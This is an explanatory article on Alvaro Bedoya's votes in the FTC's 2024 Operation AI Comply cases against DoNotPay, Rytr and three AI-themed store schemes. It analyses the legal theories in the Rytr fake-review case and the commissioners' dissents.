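# Alvaro Bedoya's votes in the FTC's Operation AI Comply, 2024

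## The five cases and how Bedoya voted

Alvaro Bedoya voted for all five enforcement actions in Operation AI Comply, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced on September 25, 2024. The agency accused the targeted companies of using artificial intelligence, or claims about it, to mislead consumers. Bedoya, a privacy lawyer and Democratic appointee, held one of the commission's five seats in 2024. Commissioners vote on whether the FTC brings a case.

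The Commission voted 5-0 in four of the cases and 3-2 in the case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce product reviews. The FTC's announcement named only the two who voted no on Rytr, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, which leaves Chair Lina Khan, Rebecca Slaughter and Bedoya as the majority.

### The law behind the charges

All five cases rest at least partly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it bears on what people choose to buy or do.

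Unfairness is a separate charge that doesn't require a lie. Holyoak quoted the statutory test in her Rytr dissent, printed with the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). The conduct must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

Under the theory of means and instrumentalities, a firm also breaks Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive consumers. In this sweep, the theory matters for the case against Rytr.

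DoNotPay and Rytr both settled by consent order, a binding settlement with the FTC reached without a trial and usually without the company admitting fault. FTC staff draft a complaint and negotiate terms with the company. The commissioners then vote on whether they have reason to believe the company broke the law and whether to accept the proposed order. If they accept it, the public gets 30 days to comment. The commissioners then review the order again and either make it final or withdraw from it. A commissioner can therefore vote twice on the same settlement, as Bedoya did with DoNotPay.

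The other three cases went to federal court, where the FTC sued and judges temporarily halted the businesses and put them under receivers.

### The cases and their outcomes

| Case | What the company sold or claimed | Alleged loss or payment | Vote to bring the case | Outcome to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" that could replace a human one | $193,000 payment | 5-0 | Final consent order, January 2025 |
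| Rytr | An AI tool that wrote reviews and testimonials | No payment | 3-2 | Consent order, which the FTC cancelled in December 2025 |
| Ascend Ecom | AI-powered online stores with quick passive income | At least $25 million lost | 5-0 | Court order of August 2025: sales ban and $25 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Training and ready-made stores for an AI-powered "empire" | Up to $35,000 per store buyer | 5-0 | Court order of May 2025: sales ban and $9,786,124 judgment, partly suspended |
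| FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from stores run with AI software | More than $15.9 million lost | 5-0 | Settlement of July 2025: sales ban and $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |

The three online-store cases are traditional business opportunity cases in which the sellers used AI as a selling point. Ascend's operators, William Basta and Jeremy Leung, charged customers tens of thousands of dollars to open stores on sites such as Amazon and Walmart, and required them to spend tens of thousands more on stock. They promised five-figure monthly income by the second year. According to the FTC, almost none of their customers earned it. The agency also accused Ascend of pressing customers to change or delete bad reviews, and of threatening to withhold a "guaranteed buyback" from those who had posted them.

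Peter Prusinowski's Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training for almost $2,000 and finished online stores for as much as $35,000. It claimed in social media ads that clients earned $10,000 a month, but the FTC alleged that it had no evidence for this. Bratislav Rozenfeld ran his business as Passive Scaling until customers began asking for refunds and suing, then renamed it FBA Machine in 2023. Its sales agents called the investment "risk-free". The FTC sued Rozenfeld in June 2024 and added the case to the sweep in September.

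All three ended in settlements with a permanent ban on selling business opportunities. The FTC reported that the court entered the Ecommerce Empire Builders order on May 8, 2025, and that the defendants had to hand over assets including rental properties and luxury watches. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures Inc* (2025), Judge Sherilyn Peace Garnett of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California also barred the defendants from misrepresenting that a product will use AI to maximize revenue. The FTC filed its proposed order against FBA Machine in federal court in New Jersey.

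Customers are likely to get back less than the full judgments. In each case, part of the judgment is suspended because the defendants could not pay it, and the full amount comes due only if they lied about their finances.

Bedoya did not vote on the three settlements in the store cases. President Donald Trump fired him and Slaughter in March 2025, and the Commission later approved each settlement 3-0. The firings led to Trump v. Slaughter, in which the Supreme Court held in June 2026 that a president may remove commissioners like them, as Mike Masnick recounts on Techdirt's *alvaro bedoya* page. Bedoya's votes in the store cases were only to sue, so they are not evidence of his view of the settlement terms.

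### No statement by Bedoya

Bedoya published no statement on any of these five cases, though commissioners often publish one with a vote to explain it or to limit what others read into it. The FTC's announcement mentions statements only by Holyoak and Ferguson, and the same statements appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with the notices for DoNotPay and Rytr. The FTC's list of commissioners' statements on technology has four entries on these two settlements, all by Holyoak or Ferguson, with Khan joining one.

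Bedoya did comment on other matters. The same list includes a statement he wrote on the children's online privacy rule and two by Khan that he joined, on the ride-hailing company Lyft and the data broker Mobilewalla. He had also commented on an earlier AI case, the FTC's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition to spot shoplifters. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) quotes his description of the remedy as a "comprehensive algorithmic fairness program".

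Bedoya's lack of a written statement on the five cases is not very significant. Slaughter wrote nothing on them either, and commissioners who win a vote have less reason to write than those who lose, because the complaint can serve as their explanation.

No speech, interview or post in which Bedoya discusses the five cases has come to light, though this is weaker evidence than the official listings, since nobody indexes every panel and podcast. His known remarks on AI are more general, and most of them came earlier. On April 5, 2023, he argued that the unpredictability of generative AI does not excuse companies from their duty to protect consumers, according to Grande (2023), in *AI May Be New But It's Not Unregulated, FTC's Bedoya Says*. In the same speech, he told a conference of privacy professionals that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws cover AI, according to MediaPost's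 *FTC Commissioner Challenges 'Myth' That Artificial Intelligence Is Unregulated*. His interview on AI with Hendrix (2024), *FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya on Algorithmic Fairness, Voice Cloning, and the Future*, appeared in February 2024, seven months before the sweep. In June 2026, he complained to the television host Rachel Maddow about the FTC as a whole, saying it had become a "billionaire's fan club", according to Welch (2026), in *Former FTC Commissioner Warns Rachel Maddow*.

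The 2023 speech is broadly consistent with Bedoya's five votes. It does little to explain the contested vote, because Ferguson also thinks ordinary consumer protection law applies to AI companies, and said so in the DoNotPay case.

### DoNotPay, the case all five supported

DoNotPay promised subscribers help with consumer and legal problems, and for much of the period in question it charged them $36 every two months. Its advertisements called the service "the world's first robot lawyer" and told people they could sue anyone at the press of a button. The company's chief executive spoke of replacing the $200 billion legal industry with AI. Its website also carried a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, that praised the robot's work by comparing it to that of human lawyers. The FTC's *Complaint* traces the quotation to a high-school student's opinion piece on the newspaper's platform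 for young people.

Customers got much less, according to the FTC. In the feature for suing over an assault, for example, the chatbot asked the victim for a short phrase describing the incident. It then invited further questions or concerns, but gave the same irrelevant reply about account settings whatever the person typed. The feature finally produced a half-page demand letter containing the phrase, a sum of money and a warning that failure to settle could prove expensive.

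DoNotPay's system combined a language-processing model, chatbot software and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The FTC alleged that nobody had trained any of it on a comprehensive and current body of federal and state law, and that DoNotPay had not tested whether the legal features performed like a human lawyer. It also alleged that the company's employees had not checked the quality of the documents and advice that most of those features produced, and that the company had not employed or retained an attorney to do so.

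Much of the FTC's case depended on these missing tests. Its first count charged that DoNotPay's claims that its chatbot worked like a human lawyer were false, misleading or "not substantiated at the time the representations were made". An advertiser needs evidence for a factual claim about performance before making it. So the FTC did not have to prove that the chatbot performed worse than an attorney, only that DoNotPay had nothing to support its claims when it made them.

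The second count concerned plainer falsehoods. DoNotPay advertised a tool that would check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations, using only the owner's email address, and save the business a claimed $125,000 in legal fees. The tool did no such analysis, according to the FTC. The company also advertised membership features, including customized non-compete agreements and residential leases, at times when members could not use them.

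The State Bar of California opened an investigation into DoNotPay in November 2021, and two months later the company's chief executive promised to drop the "robot lawyer" claim. In June 2023 the Bar sent a cease-and-desist notice, and the company replied that it had removed the phrase from its website and social media. FTC staff still found the phrase on TikTok that August and in the Apple and Google app stores that November.

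DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It told Gizmodo (*DoNotPay Has to Pay Up Over World's First Robot Lawyer*) that the case concerned "a few hundred customers some years ago", out of millions, and services it had long since discontinued. The $193,000 it paid is compatible with a small group, since it equals about 5,400 payments of $36, or about 900 people subscribing for a year. "Some years ago" is harder to reconcile with the FTC's screenshots, the latest of which were less than a year old when the settlement was announced.

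Besides requiring the payment, the FTC's *Decision and Order* bars DoNotPay from claiming that its service operates like a human lawyer unless the claim is true and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for it. That evidence must come from tests or studies that draw on professional expertise, are conducted and evaluated objectively, and use methods the profession accepts as accurate. The same rule covers performance claims for any other online professional service the company might sell, such as accounting, translation or medicine. DoNotPay also had to email everyone who first subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement and the claims it could no longer make without proof. The order runs for at least 20 years.

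Those terms don't stop DoNotPay from selling legal help through a chatbot, or from claiming that the product is as good as a lawyer if it can prove the claim.

Two advocacy groups asked for additional requirements during the comment period. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted disclaimers about possible errors, an explanation of how the AI works, and limits on data collection. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before and after deployment. The Commission refused both groups' requests and explained why in letters published as the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025). It said the core deception was overstating the service's legal capabilities, and it thought the ban on unsupported claims was enough to address that. It also thought limits on data collection went beyond what the complaint alleged.

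Those reply letters are the closest thing to reasoning on DoNotPay that Bedoya is known to have endorsed. The FTC reports that the commissioners voted 5-0 on January 16, 2025, to approve the final order and send the letters, though the order and letters are dated January 14 and the FTC has not explained the difference. Bedoya didn't write the letters, and his vote to send them doesn't mean he agreed with every sentence. Still, he was willing to close this AI case without audits or anything like the fairness program he had remarked on in Rite Aid.

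### The two concurrences

Holyoak and Khan voted for the DoNotPay settlement in September 2024 but also wanted to limit how it was read. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) wrote that people can benefit from AI only if they can trust what companies say about it. She added that the case should not push consumers toward expensive professionals or discourage companies from offering cheaper alternatives to lawyers. Khan joined the statement. Bedoya and Slaughter did not, and neither gave a reason. A supporter of the settlement would need to reject little in the statement, so their decision not to join is poor evidence that they disagreed with it.

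In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) wrote that he was "happy to vote for this complaint". In his view, the Commission was holding AI companies to the same standards of honest conduct as every other industry, not regulating AI as such, which Congress has not given the FTC the power to do. He also declined to endorse the California Bar's position that DoNotPay was practicing law without a license. He doubted that the public would benefit from enforcing the lawyers' monopoly against a company that built a system that gave accurate legal advice.

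Ferguson and Khan could agree on DoNotPay because the seller itself had made the false claims. The company wrote the advertisements, the customers who read them paid for the product, and the FTC could compare the product with what was promised. The online-store cases followed the same pattern, with much larger losses. The FTC could decide all four cases without judging how far a toolmaker is responsible for what its customers do or predicting how someone else would use the product. In Rytr the commissioners had to do both, because any fake review that reached the public would have come from one of Rytr's subscribers.

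## The case for the Rytr complaint

Rytr sold a general AI writing assistant that let subscribers choose from 43 "use cases", including emails, blog posts, product descriptions and story plots. In April 2021 the company began offering one called "Testimonial & Review". The complaint that Bedoya voted to issue deals only with that feature. The majority argued that the feature produced reviews that would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them, and that it had hardly any honest use.

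### How the review tool worked

A user chose a language and a tone, such as "formal", "critical", "worried" or "funny", then typed a few keywords or phrases. The user could also set a level of creativity, from "none" to "max", and ask for up to three versions. The software then wrote the reviews, which the user could copy and post on any website.

The free version capped output. For $9 a month a subscriber got 100,000 characters, and for $29 there was no limit. Rytr earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023, though the FTC did not say how much of this was related to reviews.

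In one of the FTC's examples, a user entered "this product" as the name and "dog shampoo" as the review title. The software returned a review written as if by a thrilled dog owner, who said their dog smelled better than ever, shed less and had a shinier coat. The review also said the shampoo was easy to use and recommended that everyone try it. The user had supplied none of these details, or even said they had a dog, yet someone whose dog sheds might well buy the shampoo because of that review.

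Another example is more damaging to Rytr, because the user did enter something about an experience. The user gave the name as "this roofing company near me" and the title as "called them for roof inspection". The resulting review didn't mention an inspection. Its supposed author was a professional roofer who had used the company for over two years and liked its prices and staff. However, the FTC chose the examples, and its complaint reports no test of how often the output strayed from what users typed.

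According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 more than 1,000 and 630 more than 100. One subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or about 1,260 a day. At $29 a month, that is less than a tenth of a cent per review. Another generated over 83,000 reviews for specific packing and moving services. A third generated hundreds for garage door repair companies in 13 cities, from Seattle to Port St. Lucie, and a fourth generated thousands for a business whose name matched the subscriber's business email.

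It is very hard to think of an honest explanation for these accounts, since no customer hires thousands of movers. But the FTC did not say how many people used the review feature, or how many used it once or twice. Rytr claimed on its website that its writing service had more than 8 million users, according to a comment on the case by the consumer group Truth in Advertising (2024). The heavy users could therefore be a tiny minority. The FTC also did not identify any review that a subscriber had posted, a gap the dissenters stressed.

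### The two counts

In its first count, the FTC used the theory of means and instrumentalities, charging that Rytr had supplied subscribers with the means to generate false and deceptive reviews. The people at risk were the shoppers who might read those reviews, and the count did not allege that Rytr had lied to its subscribers.

The second count charged unfairness and followed the statutory test. Shoppers would waste money on products they would not otherwise have bought, and honest businesses would lose sales to those with fake reviews. Shoppers could not reasonably avoid this injury because the reviews looked real. The FTC argued that no benefits outweighed the harm because the public gains nothing from a service that generates unlimited false reviews.

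The claim about injury is plausible even without proof that anyone posted a Rytr review. Likely injury is enough, as Consumer Reports (2024) pointed out in its comment supporting the settlement. It also cited a Pew survey in which 82% of adults said they consulted online reviews, and an experiment by Which?, a British consumer group. Participants were significantly more likely to buy a product that Which? had told people to avoid when inflated reviews and ratings promoted it.

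The claim about benefits is weaker, because it assumes the reviews were false. A customer who treated the output as a rough draft and corrected it would get some benefit. The FTC answered that the feature had "no or de minimis" (negligible) reasonable, legitimate use, and the unfairness count depends on that allegation.

The deception count relies on the description of the tool, the sample reviews and the usage figures. In practice, it also depends on a premise it doesn't cite, that most people didn't use the feature to post truthful reviews. If most had, Rytr would look like any other supplier of a product that some customers abuse, such as a word processor.

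All five commissioners agreed that fake reviews are illegal, but they disagreed over whether Rytr had broken the law by supplying the tool. In August 2024 they voted 5-0 for a rule against creating, selling or buying fake reviews, as Gordon, Sansom and McKennie report. In its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), the Commission explained that Section 5 already prohibited the practices the rule covered, and cited reporting that AI tools made fake reviews easier to write. The rule took effect on October 21, almost four weeks after the FTC announced the Rytr settlement, and the complaint relies on Section 5 alone.

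### The argument from design

Consumer Reports gave a fuller legal defense of the complaint than the majority published. It argued that Rytr's feature was overwhelmingly likely to produce deceptive reviews even when people used it as the company intended, though it accepted that a product is not unlawful merely because somebody could misuse it. The software filled in the customer's experience, which a review is supposed to convey.

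Consumer Reports also disputed the dissenters' suggestion that people might use the reviews as drafts. It argued that an honest customer would have to replace most of the made-up details with real ones, which would leave little reason to use the tool. It found an archived page from May 2022 on which Rytr advertised "candid" reviews in four steps, none of which involved editing: select a language, select a tone, choose the review feature and add input.

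Consumer Reports overstated its case when it claimed that customers could not add their own details, since the FTC itself described a form that accepted keywords and phrases. Still, the roof inspection example suggests that adding a detail did not always help.

Consumer Reports cited QChex as a precedent. QChex let customers create checks on any bank account number without reasonable safeguards to confirm that they controlled the account. The FTC sued successfully, on the theory that failing to prevent foreseeable fraud was an unfair practice. The comparison is good in one respect, because a check, like a review, does no harm until someone uses it. Consumer Reports found the same principle in nearly a hundred data security cases since 2005, in which the FTC faulted companies for failing to guard against likely attacks.

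It denied that this amounts to strict liability, which would make a company liable for any harm a customer causes, however careful the company was. It said the FTC steps in only when a company neglects precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent. Rytr could have limited how many reviews one user generated for the same product and watched for abuse.

The argument that Rytr lacked safeguards differs somewhat from the case the FTC brought, because it implies that a version with safeguards might have been lawful. The FTC alleged that the review-writing feature had almost no legitimate use, a problem that a limit on volume would not fix.

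Other AI systems can write fake reviews too, which complicated Consumer Reports' argument. ChatGPT wrote ten fake five-star reviews of a Ukrainian restaurant in Washington when Consumer Reports asked it to. Consumer Reports thought OpenAI should take at least some measures against this, but regarded the legal question as harder because a general-purpose system gets a very wide range of requests. Anticipating every abuse takes more work, and restrictions could block valuable uses. Restricting a feature that only writes reviews would block much less of value.

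This distinction is sensible under the unfairness test, which weighs benefits against harm. It also means a case like Rytr's would do little to reduce the supply of fake reviews if the people who want them can switch to a chatbot.

Truth in Advertising argued that shoppers have no financial reason to buy software to write honest reviews, and that Rytr's marketing seemed to target companies, marketers and entrepreneurs. It concluded that people bought the tool to fabricate convincing reviews. The point about marketing helps the FTC, but the evidence is too weak for the conclusion. Rytr sold all 43 use cases together and offered a limited version of them free, so a subscription does not show which feature the customer wanted. The tens of thousands of reviews from single accounts are better evidence of purpose.

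### The order and the letters to commenters

The FTC finalized the consent order on December 16, 2024. Rytr paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC barred it from advertising or selling any service "dedicated to" or promoted for generating consumer reviews or testimonials. Rytr also had to give its managers copies of the order and file a sworn compliance report after a year. The ban was to last at least 20 years, but the FTC set the order aside on December 22, 2025.

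The ban covered true reviews as well as false ones, so Rytr could not have brought the feature back even in a form that only edited a customer's own account of their experience. But the company could keep selling its 42 other use cases, including its generators for Google and social media ads. A subscriber could presumably still have used one of those to write a review, as long as Rytr did not promote it for that.

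In the 3-2 vote that made the order final, the Commission also approved letters to eight people and groups who had commented on it, according to the FTC. Four had supported the settlement and four had opposed it. The letters are the majority's only published reply to critics. Bedoya voted to send them, but they were written in the Commission's name.

The Software & Information Industry Association, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the technology trade group TechNet and an anonymous commenter objected to holding a company liable merely for offering a service that others could use to deceive. The FTC (2024) told all four that the case depended on its facts. It said the tool could quickly generate unlimited, detailed reviews from minimal input, and some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands for certain products or companies. The Commission denied having concluded that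 a company breaks the law simply by offering to generate reviews.

That denial is compatible with the total ban on Rytr, since an order can restrict one company more tightly than the law restricts everyone else. But it gives other developers little guidance, because the Commission did not explain whether a limit on output, a form that asked for more detail or a reminder to edit would have made the feature lawful.

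Some supporters wanted a tougher order. The Consumer Federation of America and two other groups asked the Commission to make Rytr restrict its output when a prompt was clearly meant to generate reviews in bulk. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for impact assessments and records of training data. The Commission rejected both requests, as it would in DoNotPay a month later. It considered the ban broad enough and thought the assessments and records went beyond the scope of the case. So the order removed one feature and did not restrict the rest of Rytr's AI writing service.

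### What Bedoya had said and joined

Bedoya wrote nothing on Rytr, but he had already said that the law covers companies that supply AI as well as those that use it. In his April 2023 speech, "Early Thoughts on Generative AI", he said that Section 5 covers companies "making, selling or using AI", as quoted by Duball (2023) in *IAPP GPS 2023*. MediaPost quotes him as saying that a company could be accountable for unfairness when "using or releasing AI".

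He also said the FTC had often acted against companies that failed to take "reasonable measures to prevent reasonably foreseeable risks". Consumer Reports later made the same argument against Rytr, but Bedoya applied it to AI products used for "important eligibility decisions", which are very different from product reviews. Perkins Coie's *Ten Takeaways from the 2023 IAPP Global Privacy Summit* (2023) reports that he also urged developers to "think twice" before deploying a product that misleads people into thinking it is human. That warning is a little closer to the Rytr complaint, but it concerned products that deceive their own users, and Rytr's subscribers knew that software had written their reviews.

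FTC guidance from March 2023 is closer to the theory of the Rytr case. In it, the agency warned that the FTC Act can apply to making or selling a tool that is "effectively designed to deceive", even if deception is not its intended or sole purpose, according to Mondaq's *FTC Cautions Against Use of AI Designed to Deceive*. The wording is the agency's, not Bedoya's.

On September 17, 2024, eight days before the sweep, Bedoya (2024) asked in *Fifty Questions* whether people should worry less about rogue AI and more about algorithms that set their rent or wages. He also asked how chatbots that present themselves as human would affect teenagers' mental health. He did not mention fake reviews or tools that help one person deceive another.

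The best evidence of Bedoya's view on suppliers is a statement that he joined but did not write. In *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya (2024) backed a February 2024 proposal to extend a new rule against impersonating governments and businesses to those who supply the means for an impersonation scam. Khan gave the example of a developer who "knew or should have known" that scammers would use its software for making deepfakes of tax officials. She argued that the law should not shield the "upstream actors best positioned to halt unlawful use of their tools".

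Her argument fits Rytr fairly well. The company controlled the review feature, had records of how many reviews each account generated and could have switched the feature off. The example of a deepfaked tax official is an easier case, though, because the deepfake is an imitation from the start, while a generated review might occasionally match a customer's experience.

The Commission set out the proposal in the Federal Register notice *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024). An earlier version had not required suppliers to know anything about the impersonation, and several commenters warned that it could make innocent companies liable. The Commission therefore proposed to cover only suppliers with "knowledge or reason to know" that others will use their goods or services for unlawful impersonation. A firm has reason to know if it has facts from which it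 should have realized what its customers would do. The Commission added that supplying the means for such scams was already illegal under Section 5, and that the amended rule would let it seek civil penalties.

The FTC did not expressly allege in the Rytr complaint that the company knew, or had reason to know, what its subscribers would do with the reviews. Consumer Reports tried to fill that gap by arguing that Rytr must have understood that its software made up anecdotes, which is hard to deny. It also argued that Rytr specifically knew of customers who generated thousands of reviews for the same products. That is less certain, because the FTC alleged only that the company's records contained the figures, and Rytr's staff may not have read them.

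Unread records might still give Rytr reason to know. Consumer Reports relied on an older test, under which a supplier is liable if it knows or has reason to know that consumers "may possibly be deceived". The Federal Register notice words this as "knowledge or reason to expect", which makes little practical difference. Either version would be easier for the FTC to meet than the proposed impersonation rule, which would require it to show that the supplier had reason to know its customers *will* break the law.

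## The dissents by Ferguson and Holyoak

Ferguson and Holyoak thought the majority had punished Rytr for selling a tool that other people might misuse. Ferguson wrote about the deception count and Holyoak mainly about the unfairness count, and each joined the other's dissent.

### Where the theory came from

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) traced the means and instrumentalities doctrine to a Supreme Court case about underwear, FTC v. Winsted Hosiery (1922). The company labeled its cartons with phrases such as "Natural Wool", though some of the underwear was only 10% wool. It argued that the trade understood the labels. Justice Louis Brandeis rejected that defense because the labels still misled shoppers, and the company had given retailers "the means of consummating a fraud".

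*Winsted Hosiery* concerned unfair competition. Congress added the ban on unfair or deceptive practices to Section 5 only in 1938, as Denman (1952) explained in *Lichtenstein et al. v. Federal Trade Commission*. According to Ferguson, courts and the FTC then applied the theory to deception, usually in two kinds of case.

In one kind, a company supplies something that is inherently deceptive or has no purpose except to help someone break Section 5. Ferguson's examples were mislabeled art and punch boards, which the FTC pursued for decades. A punch board was a small lottery in which a shopper paid to push a slip of paper out of a hole and won a prize if the slip had the right number. The FTC treated selling goods this way as an unfair practice and went after both the boards' makers and the shops that used them.

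The other kind involves passing misleading marketing material down a chain. For example, a manufacturer might give retailers a deceptive price list, and the retailers then repeat the prices in their advertisements. Similarly, the organizers of a pyramid scheme might write false claims for their recruits to use.

Both dissenters cited a case of this second kind, against Shell Oil. Shell sold an ingredient for fuel additives and gave its customers promotional material about a test in which the ingredient improved a car's acceleration by 32 feet. Two customers put the 32-foot claim on their own packaging, though the test had used gasoline treated with the ingredient for 5,000 miles, not their products. The *Public Statement of Chairman Pitofsky, Commissioner Anthony and Commissioner Thompson* (2000) held Shell responsible because the company had supplied the unsupported claims and encouraged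 customers to repeat them.

Swindle replied in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* (2000) that a company is liable under this theory only for its own misrepresentations. Shell had told its customers to assess their products for themselves, so he thought the false claims were the customers'. He worried about what the decision would mean for other ingredient suppliers and for testing laboratories. The commissioners disagreed over whose claims had reached the public, but even those who voted against Shell relied on claims that Shell had written.

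Ferguson admitted that courts and the FTC have been inconsistent, sometimes describing means and instrumentalities as a company's own violation and sometimes as a form of aiding and abetting someone else's. The distinction matters because, as Swindle noted, a 1994 Supreme Court decision on securities fraud, Central Bank of Denver, cast doubt on whether the FTC can bring aiding-and-abetting cases under Section 5.

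### Ferguson on tools with lawful uses

Ferguson thought Rytr fitted neither kind of case because it had made no false statement and its tool was not inherently deceptive. A customer could use the tool to draft an honest review. He argued that the majority's theory would apply just as well to the makers of pencils, paper, printers and smartphones, since people can use them to deceive. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* of December 2025 contains the same list.

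*Hamilton Mfg. Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Prettyman, 1952), which neither dissenter cited, supports Ferguson. The FTC had ordered a company to stop selling punch boards that "may be used" in lotteries for merchandise, and the company objected to those words. The FTC's own lawyers told the court that it would be "absurd and ridiculous" to read them as covering any device that could possibly be used that way. The court changed the order to cover only boards "designed or intended" for such lotteries.

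But the majority relied on more than the possibility of misuse. The FTC alleged that the review feature had no legitimate use, or almost none, which is not true of a pencil. "If this were true, then I might agree" with filing the complaint, Ferguson wrote, because courts had long allowed the FTC to ban products with no reasonable use except to help people break Section 5.

Ferguson called the allegation that the review-writing tool was good only for fraud "pure ipse dixit", meaning that the majority had asserted it without proof. If it were true, he would have expected the FTC to find at least one person who had used the tool to deceive consumers, but the complaint did not name any. He also thought the tool had an obvious honest use. Writing a short, thoughtful review takes time, he argued, citing Blaise Pascal's remark that he would have written a shorter letter if he had had more time.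 A customer could start from a generated draft, remove whatever was wrong and post the rest without breaking any law.

The punch-board cases support Ferguson less on this point than he suggests. Both dissenters cited *Peerless Products, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Hastings, 1960), in which the company sold mostly boards with no prizes or winning numbers marked on them. Buyers could have used these boards to award cash, which the FTC conceded it had no power to stop. The court upheld the FTC's order anyway because the boards were "designed and used primarily" for merchandise lotteries. So the FTC can act against a product's maker even when the product has lawful uses.

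The evidence in Peerless was much better than in Rytr, though. Peerless's customers testified that they had easily adapted the boards and used them mainly to distribute merchandise. The FTC had no similar testimony from Rytr's subscribers, and its usage figures showed how much some subscribers had generated but not what they did with it.

### What a supplier has to know

Ferguson accepted that a company can be liable for supplying a product with both lawful and unlawful uses. But he argued that the FTC must show that the company knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5. Otherwise, the law would punish innocent companies for what strangers later did with their products.

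His main precedent was Waltham Watch. A company that had acquired the name of a famous Massachusetts watchmaker licensed it to David Singer, who sold clocks imported from Germany. Singer's advertisements passed these off as the old firm's work. The company had a contractual right to approve the advertising, and its officers knew of many complaints, but it did not cancel the license until more than two months after the FTC filed its case. Duffy (1963), in *Waltham Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, held that the company could not "sit back and ignore the complaints".

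Ferguson read this as a case in which knowledge made an otherwise neutral license unlawful. That is a fair reading of the facts, but Duffy did not say that knowledge was necessary. He stated more broadly that those who give others the means to mislead the public are themselves guilty of violating Section 5. The case is good evidence that a supplier who knows about fraud and does nothing is liable, but weaker evidence that a supplier who doesn't know is safe.

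Ferguson's position has some support elsewhere. In *Consolidated Mfg Co v. Federal Trade Commission* (1952), one of the punch-board decisions he cited, the Fourth Circuit approved of the FTC policing those who "designedly and deliberately" help others sell by lottery. He also pointed out that a company is liable for deception by its marketing affiliates only if it knows about the deception and either takes part in it or has the authority to control it. Courts apply a similar rule to executives whose companies break the law. The Commission had itself added a knowledge requirement to its proposed impersonation rule earlier in 2024.

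Ferguson was inconsistent about how much a supplier must know to be liable. He first said that "reason to know" is enough, but ended by saying the government must at least show that a defendant "knew that he was participating" in someone else's violation. The difference could decide a case like Rytr's, because the company's usage records might have met the easier standard even if nobody there had read them. Ferguson did not mention the heaviest users in his dissent, so he never explained why their activity was not enough to make Rytr liable.

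### The comparison with copyright

Ferguson also drew on two Supreme Court cases about products that people used to infringe copyright. In Sony (1984), the Court held that the maker of the Betamax video recorder was not liable for its customers' illegal copying, because the machine was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a program to watch later. In Grokster (2005), it ruled against a company that distributed file-sharing software and had encouraged people to infringe. The software could share any kind of file, but the company had marketed it to users of Napster, a similar program popular for pirating music, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

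The two cases suggest that a company should not be liable just because some customers misuse its product, but may be liable if it promotes the misuse. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr told anyone to post fake reviews.

In Cox v. Sony, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court limited supplier liability further than Ferguson had. Music companies had won a $1 billion verdict against an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. The Court threw out the verdict, holding that a provider is liable only if it encouraged the infringement or supplied a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement is not enough, though under Ferguson's rule a supplier's knowledge could be.

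Copyright decisions don't control how courts read Section 5, so these cases support Ferguson only by analogy. The analogy is also weaker for a single-purpose feature than for an internet connection, which people use for almost everything. If Rytr's review feature had almost no honest use, the FTC could argue that Rytr had tailored it to deception. The copyright cases therefore don't resolve the disagreement about honest uses.

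### Premature regulation and free speech

The FTC may bring a case only if doing so is in the public interest, and Ferguson gave two further reasons for thinking this one was not. The first was that regulating AI so aggressively was premature, because neither the technology's critics nor its enthusiasts understood its potential. He credited America's commercial success partly to its tolerance of new industries, and worried that companies would stop innovating if they were liable for any illegal use a "clever fraudster" might find.

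Ferguson accepted that ordinary law applies to AI companies, as his vote against DoNotPay shows. He wrote that the law should punish people who lie and cheat with AI no differently than if they had used "quill and parchment". His argument about timing therefore depends on his legal argument. If supplying the review feature was an ordinary violation of Section 5, his principle would favor enforcing the law even though the technology is new.

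Second, he argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the things people need for speech, and cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink. In his view, the majority's theory would let the FTC ban Microsoft Word because someone might write a fake review with it, or Adobe Photoshop because someone had used it to fake a celebrity endorsement.

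This is the least developed part of the dissent. Ferguson gave it one paragraph and did not discuss the fact that the government can restrict misleading commercial speech, including fake reviews, much more freely. His concern is more persuasive for people who wanted help writing an honest review, because the ban covered their speech too. The deception count also depends on how many such people there were.

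### Holyoak on harm and benefits

In her dissenting statement, Holyoak (2024) argued that the unfairness count failed at the first step, substantial injury. She wrote that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted a Rytr review, and that it had treated drafts as finished reviews by assuming that users posted them without checking or correcting them. She thought this implausible because the tool offered users up to three versions to compare.

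She also doubted the usage figures, since a subscriber might have spread 100 reviews over months or years. In her view, paying for unlimited output did not show that a subscriber wanted unlimited reviews.

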